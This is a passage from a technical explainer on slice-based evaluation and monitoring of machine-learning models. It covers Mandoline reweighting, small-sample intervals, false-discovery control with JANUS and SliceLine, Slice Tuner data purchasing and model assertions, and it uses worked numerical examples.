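An older approach, importance weighting, compares the raw inputs instead of the slices. Its estimates can be badly wrong when the two datasets differ in some irrelevant way. If a new camera stamps a logo on every live image, almost no test image looks like live data, and the few that do receive very large weights. Chen, Goel and colleagues simulated such a case. When the irrelevant feature was rare enough in the test data, the older method's error was larger than the difference it was supposed to correct, while Mandoline's relative error was 0.01. The feature didn't affect Mandoline because none of the slices were based on it.

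### When the estimate fails

Mandoline's main assumption is that, within each slice pattern, live examples are as hard for the model as test examples. Suppose the first snow of winter cuts accuracy at night from 70% to 55%. The true live accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 55 = 79%, but the estimate remains 85% because it still uses the 70% measured on the old test set. Mandoline can correct for a slice becoming more common but cannot detect that it has become harder, which is what a team monitoring that slice most wants to know.

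The method also assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same, but the answer to the question about the president's height can change when a new president takes office. Every slice pattern in live traffic must appear in the test set, because weighting can't make up for missing examples. If a pattern has only a few examples, the estimate becomes less certain. In a test set of 1,000 images, one night image normally moves the score by 0.1 points, but with a weight of four it moves the score by 0.4.

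Mistakes in slice membership can weaken the correction. Suppose the brightness rule captures 90% of night images and 5% of daytime ones. The captured share rises from 13.5% of the test set to 39% of live traffic. The model is right on about 78% of the captured test images and 95% of the rest, so simple reweighting gives about 88% instead of the true 85%. The estimate is too high because the captured test images include many easy daytime scenes, while nearly all the captured live images were taken at night.

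Chen, Goel and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they knew the right answers for the "live" data and could check the estimates. The average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Test | No adjustment | Best importance-weighting method | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces, many more of them blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
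| Pairs of sentences, new genres of text | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The first two tests favoured the method, because the researchers created the change themselves by altering how common the recorded slices were. In the first, they raised the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30%. The comments test did show that simple rules can be good enough, since the estimates were no worse when keyword searches replaced the recorded identity labels.

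The third test is closer to what a deployed model might face. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the target data came from a wider range of genres than the labelled data. The slices were based on the model's answer and how uncertain it was. Mandoline's worst error across eight models was 5.9 points, while every other method was off by at least 14.6 points on some model. Its average error of 3.6 points is still too large to enforce a release rule with a one-point tolerance. Mandoline ranked the eight models mostly correctly but mixed up the order of the top three, which were within a point of each other.

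The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of slices. In a fourth test, the target data consisted entirely of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reused words from the first. With one slice for such overlap, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. The slice captured the increase in overlap, but not the increase in overlapping pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. The researchers could see this improvement only because they had the labels, and a team without labels would not know which estimate to trust.

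Some labels are therefore necessary, even if they arrive late or cover only a sample of live data. A hospital, for example, may learn the correct diagnosis weeks after the model's prediction. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes two tests for deployed medical models that closely resemble the release rules. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable margin from its level before deployment, and the second checks whether performance meets a specified standard. The first test can also be run on subgroups of patients, so it could detect the kind of decline within a slice that reweighting misses.

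### Language-model products

Products built on large language models are harder to monitor because there is often no single right answer. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. They found that teams often have another language model judge the answers or use ratings from people. For a system that looks up documents before it answers, they recommend scoring the search and the answer separately, since a bad answer may be due to the search or to the model that writes the answer.

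The review lists both automatic detection of weak slices and manual investigation of slices among current techniques, but it found little evidence about how well any kind of monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in a live product. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside the academic literature, much of it from vendors.

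Problems with Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 show some of the difficulties of such monitoring. In August and early September, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation but was caused by three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, each needing its own adjustments. The company admitted, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that its evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting. Its privacy practices also made the faults harder to investigate.

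The second incident came in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces new complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that other companies use to access the models. One change was an instruction to limit final answers to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. Anthropic ran broader tests during its investigation and found a 3% drop on two models. It withdrew the instruction four days after release.

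In both incidents, the useful slices may have had little to do with what users were asking. A fault on one type of chip that handles 5% of requests could halve the success rate for those requests and barely change the average. A report by chip would show the fault, but a slicing function that reads only conversation text cannot produce that report. The operator has to record the chip, the product and the version of the instructions with each request, much as Overton's engineers tagged each label with its source. These records also reveal less about users than their conversations do, which matters to a company whose privacy rules limit what its engineers can read.

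## Telling a real weakness from chance

A slice that makes up 0.1% of a product's traffic has about ten examples in a random test set of 10,000. If the model gets eight of them right, it scores 80%, but a different ten could easily have given 60% or 100%. The standard error, a measure of how much such a score typically varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points.

### Intervals for small slices

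The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For eight right answers out of ten, that is 55% to 105%. If all ten answers are right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten examples can't prove the model perfect.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a share *p* of right answers among *n* examples, with *z* = 1.96, it is

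(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommended the Wilson interval for small samples, along with the similar Jeffreys interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small language-model evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The paper adds that each part of a large benchmark is itself a small sample. The same is true of slices.

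The Wilson interval works for accuracy, error rate and recall, but not for F1, for which Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods. The interval also assumes that the examples are independent. Ten frames from one drive down a street carry less information than ten from different streets, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Some tools don't calculate statistics from very few examples. The evalstats package, which Arawjo (2026) describes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports none for fewer than 15 examples.

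### Collecting more examples on purpose

In stratified sampling, a team draws a chosen number of test examples from each slice instead of sampling all traffic at random. To collect 200 examples from a slice that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the team has to run the slicing function on about 200,000 stored inputs, but people need to label only the 200 that the function captures. The standard error falls from 13 points to less than three. Reweighting the slices, as Mandoline does, still gives an average over all traffic.

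The standard advice on how many examples to draw from each group is meant to make the overall average as precise as possible. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation, in which each group's share of the sample matches its share of the data. That would give the slice ten examples again. Neyman allocation also gives more examples to groups whose results vary more, but it still favours large groups, as the formula in *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) shows. If the model is right on 80% of the slice and 95% of everything else, Neyman allocation would give the slice about 18 of 10,000 examples. A team that wants to measure accuracy on the slice itself has to oversample it.

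Sometimes no more examples can be collected, as with patients who belong to several small groups at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates the scores of all the groups together, so that the estimate for a small group also uses data from the others. These estimates were considerably more accurate than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups. The method is less suited to finding a weakness that occurs in only one group, because it relies on patterns that the groups share.

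### Why searching produces false alarms

A statistical test assumes that a slice has no special weakness and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the p-value. A team that tests at the 5% level reports a slice if its p-value is at most 0.05, so each slice without a weakness has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

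Chung and colleagues calculate that eight such tests have a 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. A search runs far more tests. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) presents a program that searches tables for weak slices. On one census dataset, the program evaluated 12,021 slices that combined two properties and 27,288 that combined three. If none of them had a real weakness, testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

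Picking the worst slice also exaggerates its weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 slices, and each slice has 50 examples. The worst slice will score about 69% on average, but about 80% on new examples. A team that changed the model between the two measurements would probably credit the change with an 11-point improvement.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but with thousands of tests only very large differences can pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false alarms and limits their share among the reported slices. That share, averaged over many repetitions of the audit, is the false discovery rate. The procedure has four steps:

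1. Calculate a p-value for every slice examined, including those that look fine.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank *r* a limit of *q* × *r* / *L*, where *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate and *L* is the number of slices.
4. Find the lowest-ranked p-value that is within its limit, and report that slice and all those above it.

With ten slices and *q* = 5%, the result might be:

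| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.050 | no |

The slice at rank 3 exceeds its own limit but is still reported because the slice at rank 4 is within its limit. Uncorrected tests would report five slices, and Bonferroni would report only one.

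The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which is not always true when slices share examples. The procedure also needs all the p-values before it can produce any results, so it does not suit a search that a user can extend at any time.

### Alpha-investing

Slice Finder, the program by Chung and colleagues, is such a search. It returns a few weak slices, and the user can then ask for more. It therefore uses alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in *Alpha-Investing*. This method decides on each slice in turn and doesn't require the total number of slices in advance.

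The method treats the tolerance for false alarms as a budget, called wealth. Before each test, the program chooses a level *a* at which to run it. According to the rule in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), a test that finds nothing costs *a*/(1 − *a*), and a discovery adds a fixed reward. Suppose the starting wealth and the reward are both 0.05:

| Test | Level | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
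| 1 | 0.02 | nothing found | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.02 | weak slice found | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.04 | nothing found | 0.038 |

Testing has to stop when the wealth runs out. Slice Finder stakes all of its wealth on each test, so a single failure ends the search. Other policies stake only part of the wealth each time. Slice Finder tests simple, large slices first, on the assumption that most real weaknesses will turn up early. If that assumption is wrong, one unlucky test can end the search before it reaches the weaknesses later in the order. In an experiment on census data, Slice Finder's method was slightly more accurate than Benjamini–Hochberg or Bonferroni.

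Foster and Stine note that alpha-investing controls a weaker quantity than the false discovery rate: the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of all discoveries. Suppose half of a team's audits each report one slice, which is a false discovery, and the other half each report 19 slices, all real. The audits then average 0.5 false discoveries and 10 discoveries in total, a ratio of 5%, even though half of them report only a false discovery.

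### A fresh holdout set

The most flexible remedy is to divide the labelled examples into two sets before looking at any results. The team searches the first set however it likes, picks a few candidate slices, writes down their exact definitions, and tests only those on the second set, called the holdout set. If a search through 40,000 slices yields five candidates, the team has to correct for only five tests. The exaggeration also disappears, because the holdout examples played no part in choosing the slices. However, each set is smaller than the original, so a slice with 40 examples has only about 20 in each set after an even split.

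Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the effect of fresh data in a related task, in which language models looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as when an image generator draws mostly right-handed people. Without statistical tests, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the search method. The researchers then used half of the queries to find patterns and half to test them, with a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for any relation between the tests. This reduced the share of false patterns to about their 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries.

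### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a procedure called JANUS, which combines a correction for testing many candidates with a holdout check. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it takes the model's error rate on examples with the property and subtracts the error rate on examples without it.

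JANUS then creates decoys by shuffling a property's "yes" and "no" labels among the examples. A decoy has as many "yes" examples as the original property but no connection to the model's errors, so any difference in error rate between its "yes" and "no" examples is due to chance. JANUS uses the decoys to choose the smallest threshold at which an estimated 10% or less of the selected properties are there by chance. Suppose six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys exceed a threshold. Since 4% of the decoys pass, about 0.4 of the ten real properties would be expected to pass by chance. That is about 7% of the six selected, so the threshold is acceptable.

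JANUS then tests each selected property on the holdout set. It confirms the property if both groups have enough examples, the error rate is higher in the same group as before, and the difference is at least ten points.

The researchers first tried this on a task with a built-in difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table linked each project directly to its code. In the hard version, the model had to go from project to vendor, from vendor to subsidiary, and from subsidiary to code. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. With 80 questions for discovery and 80 held out, JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

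| Property | Error with it | Error without it | Difference in discovery set | Difference in holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
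| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five all involve the long chain and probably reflect one weakness. In several errors, the model gave a vendor or subsidiary instead of the code, as if it had stopped partway. The three largest differences in the discovery set were all smaller in the holdout set, as expected when differences are selected for their size. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random splits, JANUS confirmed the long chain in every split but confirmed three of the other properties in only 132 to 144, so the count of six depends partly on the split.

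JANUS confirmed no weaknesses on samples from two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. None of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 got past the discovery stage. SliceLine listed groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2, compared with overall error rates of 44% and 51%. The comparison is not exact, because SliceLine could combine properties and use some that JANUS had excluded.

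In a separate analysis of 34 properties of LongBench v2 examples, error rates in the discovery set differed by at least ten points between examples with and without the property for 20 of them. Only one of these differences was significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple testing. Examples with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the other examples (p = 0.008). This difference was not significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and it was only five points in the holdout set.

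### False reports and missed weaknesses

On the real results, Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* = 10% chose the same six properties as JANUS and none on the public benchmarks. To compare false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the examples 50,000 times, so that every reported pattern was false. The chance of at least one false report was:

| Data | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
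|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The holdout check reduced false reports for both methods, but JANUS produced more of them throughout, partly because it used too few decoys. In a similar simulation of LongBench v2, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. For yes-or-no properties like these, the older method seems better.

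The study also simulated data of the same size with one real weakness to measure statistical power, the probability of detecting such a weakness. When the error rates inside and outside the slice differed by 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the weakness less than 10% of the time. It reached 80% power only at differences of about 36 to 37 points for the first two datasets and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2.

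Small sample sizes explain most of this. If 80 holdout examples divide evenly between a slice with a 50% error rate and a remainder with 40%, the standard error of the difference is 11 points, larger than the 10-point difference. So the empty results on the public benchmarks are little evidence that the model has no weak slices there.

### Minimum support and manual inspection

SliceLine does not correct for multiple tests, but Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely. Their reasons are that it shows only the few highest-scoring slices, usually requires each slice to contain many examples, and leaves people to inspect the results "aided by statistical tests". By default, a slice must contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

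Minimum support is a strong safeguard against chance findings in the large tables SliceLine was built for. The census dataset has about 2.5 million rows, and minimum support ensures that each slice has at least 24,000. If the model is 80% accurate everywhere, the standard error on a slice of that size is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the worst of 40,000 slices would look only about one point worse than it is. On slices of 32 examples, the standard error is seven points, and the worst of 1,000 slices would look more than 20 points worse than it is. Minimum support is therefore not a reliable safeguard in evaluations with a few hundred examples, which are common for language models.

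Showing only the top few slices keeps the list short, but chance exaggerates the weakness of those slices the most. Inspection alone can't rule out chance, because a slice that looks weak only by chance still contains real errors, and people can usually think of a reason for them. The statistical tests mentioned briefly in the argument would need a correction for multiple comparisons or fresh data.

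The weaknesses SliceLine found on the public benchmarks may still be real, since JANUS would have missed most moderate weaknesses. On the linked tables, SliceLine did find the built-in difficulty, in groups that combined a long chain with other properties and had error rates of 88% and 95%. SliceLine's output is best treated as a list of candidates to test on new examples.

### Slices written before the results

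A team that writes its slicing functions before seeing any results has much less to correct for. It runs one test per slice, perhaps 20 in all, and the examples had no influence on the definitions. Suppose a model errs on 20% of a slice and 10% of a large remainder. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the team needs about 85 examples from the slice. If the slice is one of 1,000 candidates from a search, and the team applies a Bonferroni correction on the same data, it needs about 240.

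This advantage depends on choosing the rule, its cut-off and the metric in advance. Zeno makes it easy to move a cut-off while watching the score, but a team that does this has in effect tested several slices.

Reusing one test set has a similar effect even if the definitions never change. The team sees a low score on nutrition questions, changes the model, tests again, and keeps whatever raised the score. Some of those changes will help only with the particular questions in the test set. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, using a language model that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, all judged on the same examples. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their method reduced this to zero by requiring stronger evidence as the rounds went on and telling the language model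 only whether a change had been accepted.

A report with a score for every slice reveals far more about the test questions than a total score does. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated attackers who used a leaderboard's feedback to fit its test questions. The gap between scores on the leaderboard and scores on new questions reached about four points on average across four benchmarks when the feedback covered only the total score, and about eight when it covered separate tasks. These attackers made thousands of attempts, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces similar gaps.

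Reusing test sets appears to have caused little overfitting in overall scores. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), this was mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because developers had overfitted to the old test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old sets also largely carried over to the new ones. But those test sets contain thousands of images, and a slice may have only 50, so a few lucky changes can move its score by several points. A team can keep the same slicing function for years and still get a fair test by running it on recent data and labelling a new sample of what it captures.

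## Deciding what data to collect from slice results

Collecting more training data is the usual remedy for a weak slice, but more data of the same kind reliably helps only when the slice has too few examples. A weakness that shows up again on a holdout set may instead come from wrong labels, inputs that lack the information needed to predict the label, or a model that can't represent the pattern.

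### Four causes of a weak slice

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into three parts. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as the set grows. Bias is error that remains because the type of model cannot fit the pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Noise is error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. The analysis leaves out wrong labels, which a team also has to consider.

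| Cause | What a team would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Error on the slice keeps falling as the training set grows | More examples from the slice |
| Wrong labels | Experts who relabel a sample disagree with the recorded labels | Better labels |
| Missing information | Experts can't answer from the same inputs, or near-identical inputs have different right answers | A new measurement or sensor |
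| Unsuitable model | The model also fails on its training examples from the slice, and a more flexible model does better on new ones | A different model |

A team can check for the first cause without buying anything by training on a quarter, a half and all of its existing data and plotting the slice's error against the amount of data. If the line is already flat, one of the other causes is more likely.

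Chen, Johansson and Sontag studied a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. The gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, but they estimated that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded features may explain less about women's pay than men's in these jobs. If so, finer job categories would help more than extra records.

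When the recorded features lack information needed to predict an outcome, adding examples can make the problem more visible without reducing it. In *Data-IQ* (2022), the share of ambiguous cases rose as the researchers added records, because more people with the same recorded features had different outcomes. Similarly, if a night photograph contains no trace of a cyclist in dark clothing, thousands of similar photographs won't help a detector find the cyclist, but radar might.

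In an experiment described in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers changed 25% of one patient group's positive labels to negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Accuracy for that group fell when a model could easily distinguish the groups in the images, but did not fall significantly when it could not. Collecting more labels from the same source would repeat the errors. Wrong labels in the test set can also make a good model look weak, so it makes sense to check the test labels first.

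### Why the worst slice is not always the best purchase

If a slice needs more examples, the next decision is how many to collect for it and how many for other slices. This depends on the slice's learning curve, which shows how the model's loss, a measure of how bad its answers are, falls as the training set grows. The curve often roughly follows a power law, *bn*<sup>−a</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples, *b* sets the height of the curve and *a* sets how quickly it falls.

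Suppose slice A has a loss of 2*n*<sup>−0.5</sup> and slice B has a loss of *n*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples from that slice. With 100 examples each, the losses are 0.20 and 0.63. The team can afford 300 more examples. Buying them all for A would cut its loss by 0.10, to 0.10, while buying them all for B would cut its loss by 0.08, to 0.55. The team therefore gets a slightly larger reduction by spending the money on A, even though B's loss is much higher.

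Buying examples for slice A also widens the gap between the slices from 0.43 to 0.53, while buying them for slice B narrows it to 0.35, so a team that cares about equal treatment may still choose B. Buying some of each is often better than buying only one, because each extra example from a slice helps less than the one before.

### Slice Tuner

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) is a program that calculates such a mixture. The user supplies non-overlapping slices, the price of an example from each, and a budget. The program first estimates each slice's learning curve. It trains the model on random subsets of different sizes (ten in the experiments), measures the loss on each slice and fits a power law to the results. Larger subsets count for more in the fit because their losses vary less by chance. The program fits five such curves for each slice and averages them.

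Each training run uses the same percentage of every slice, so a single run adds a point to all the curves. With ten slices, this was 11 to 12 times faster than training separately for every slice and gave similar results.

The program then decides how many examples to buy. If slice *i* has *s*<sub>i</sub> examples and the team buys *d*<sub>i</sub> more, the predicted loss is

ℓ<sub>i</sub> = *b*<sub>i</sub> × (*s*<sub>i</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>−a<sub>i</sub></sup>

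and the program chooses the purchases that minimise

Σ ℓ<sub>i</sub> + λ × Σ max(0, ℓ<sub>i</sub>/*L* − 1)

subject to Σ *c*<sub>i</sub> × *d*<sub>i</sub> = *B*. Here *L* is the current average loss across the slices, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the price of an example from slice *i*, and *B* is the budget. The first sum is the total loss. The second adds a penalty for each slice whose predicted loss is above the current average, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The problem is convex, which means that standard software can find the best solution quickly.

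For slices A and B, with all examples at the same price, the possible purchases compare as follows:

| Purchase | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 300 for A | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 300 for B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Best with λ = 0 (159 for A, 141 for B) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Best with λ = 1 (50 for A, 250 for B) | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

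With λ = 0, the program would minimise the total loss but slightly widen the gap. With λ = 1, the total loss would be slightly higher and the gap smaller. An even split of 150 each would give almost the same total loss as the best split, so optimising the split does not always help much.

### Refitting the curves as data arrives

The formula treats the slices as independent, but adding data for one slice can change the model's loss on another. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a dataset of faces, the loss rose on most other groups but fell on white women. Their program therefore collects data in rounds and refits the curves after each round.

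How much data the program buys in each round depends on the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest slice divided by that of the smallest. Suppose two slices have ten examples each, and under the formula the program would buy ten more for one and 40 more for the other. The ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5. If the ratio may rise by at most 1 per round, the program buys only half of each amount, which gives slices of 15 and 30. It then refits the curves and replans the rest of the budget. The limit can stay fixed or grow from round to round. Letting it grow saves time but gives the program fewer chances to correct a bad curve.

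On a mixture of clothing pictures and handwritten digits, spending the whole budget at once lowered the average loss but raised the largest gap between a slice's loss and the average from 0.69 to 1.17. Buying data in rounds and refitting between them reduced that gap to between 0.40 and 0.49.

### What Slice Tuner achieved

Tae and Whang tested the program on four datasets. Fashion-MNIST has ten kinds of clothing, and Mixed-MNIST adds the ten handwritten digits. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which they divided into eight slices by race and gender, and AdultCensus contains income records in four slices. They compared the program with two simple rules: collecting the same number of examples for every slice, and adding examples to the smallest slices until all are the same size. In the basic test, all slices started at the same size, so the two rules gave the same result.

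In the table below, inequality is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss. The budget was 3,000 examples, or 300 for AdultCensus.

| Dataset | Loss: before | Loss: simple rules | Loss: Slice Tuner | Inequality: before | Inequality: simple rules | Inequality: Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Mixed-MNIST | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
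| UTKFace | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| AdultCensus | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Most of the fall in loss came simply from having more data. Slice Tuner's advantage over the simple rules was small on loss and larger on inequality, especially for the first two datasets. Even so, on Mixed-MNIST the simple rules needed 15% to 100% more data to reach the same loss.

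For UTKFace, Tae and Whang paid people online four cents for each face photograph they found. Photographs of Indian women took about 50% longer to find than those of Black men, so the program treated them as 50% more expensive. For the other three datasets, Tae and Whang simulated purchases by holding back part of the data. Planning may matter more when sources differ greatly in price and the groups they cover. In simulations for *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026), planned purchases with a $500 budget gave a classifier an excess error of about 0.02, compared with more than 0.2 for two simpler plans.

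The program also did better than the simple rules when each clothing slice had only 30 training examples and the curves were very noisy. But Tae and Whang measured loss on 500 validation examples per slice, a total of 5,000, while the starting training set had 300. A real team with that many labelled examples would probably train on some of them. Tae and Whang also did not test the obvious alternative of buying examples only for the worst slice.

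Another problem is that the program's curves can fall indefinitely. Suppose a slice's true loss is 0.3 + 2*n*<sup>−0.5</sup>, where the 0.3 is due to missing information that more examples can't supply. The loss is 0.50 with 100 examples and 0.40 with 400. A power law through these two points predicts a loss of 0.24 with 10,000 examples, but the true loss would be 0.32 and could never fall below 0.30. The program would therefore overestimate the value of buying more data. Tae and Whang chose the simpler curve because it fits better when data is scarce, and refitting would correct some of the error.

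*Representation Matters* (2021) uses a fuller curve for a group's loss, with one term for the number of examples from the group, one for the size of the whole training set, and a floor. On a set of everyday images, data from outside a group had little effect on that group's loss. On skin images, only one of the two groups benefited from the other's data. The fitted values varied widely, however, so such curves are better for comparing options for collecting data than for predicting an exact loss.

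### When data for one slice harms another

In *Striving for data-model efficiency*, Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022) explain two ways in which adding data for one group can make a model worse for another. If the groups need different answers to similar inputs and the model is too simple to treat the groups differently, new data from one group makes the model fit the other less well. The remedy is a more flexible model. If the same rule applies to both groups but the new data is noisier, a small amount does harm but a large amount helps. Giving the noisier examples less weight is then better than training separate models, which would lose that benefit.

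Such harm also occurred in real data, though it was small in a test of book-rating predictions. It appeared mainly when the model already had many examples from the harmed group. In a second test, on toxic comments, larger models did not always reduce the harm and sometimes increased it. A team can keep the old model for the harmed group and use the new one for everyone else, but only if the live product can identify each input's group.

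Training on a few examples from one weak slice can also lower accuracy on others. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents an automatic method for finding weak slices in images, describes an experiment in which a classifier was trained further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose, from 84% to 86.2%, on weak slices that shared one of the two properties (white or sitting), but it fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither. The researchers think the model probably overfitted to the new pictures. Mixing them with some of the original training data might have reduced the drop.

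The source of new examples also matters. If a hospital buys all its X-rays of untreated pneumothorax from one other hospital, the model may learn to recognise that hospital's images instead of the disease. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays often lowered performance on the worst group. Balancing the two sources helped in many cases but made others worse. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from three carefully chosen hospitals reduced the performance gap between one hospital's best and worst patient groups from 33 to 5 percentage points, while adding a general mixture widened it to 41.

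### Model assertions

Calculating slice results requires labels, and a team may have millions of unlabelled images to choose from. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes short programs, called model assertions, that flag likely errors without labels. A model assertion reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found nothing wrong. Unlike a slicing function, which describes the input, an assertion can also check whether the model's answers make sense.

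For example, a parked car should not vanish from a video for a single frame. This function counts such gaps in a list that records whether the detector found the car in each frame:

```python
def flicker(seen):
    return sum(seen[t-1] and not seen[t] and seen[t+1]
               for t in range(1, len(seen) - 1))
```

Other assertions flagged three vehicles in nearly the same place, disagreement between a camera and a laser sensor, and heart-rhythm diagnoses that switched back and forth within 30 seconds. For each of six assertions, Kang and colleagues checked 50 flagged cases and found real model errors in 88% to 100% of them. The model was very confident in some of these errors, so a search for uncertain answers would have missed them.

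Assertions usually flag more examples than a team can afford to label. To choose among them, Kang and colleagues adapted methods for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays between trying unfamiliar slot machines and using those that have paid well. Their algorithm, BAL, works in rounds:

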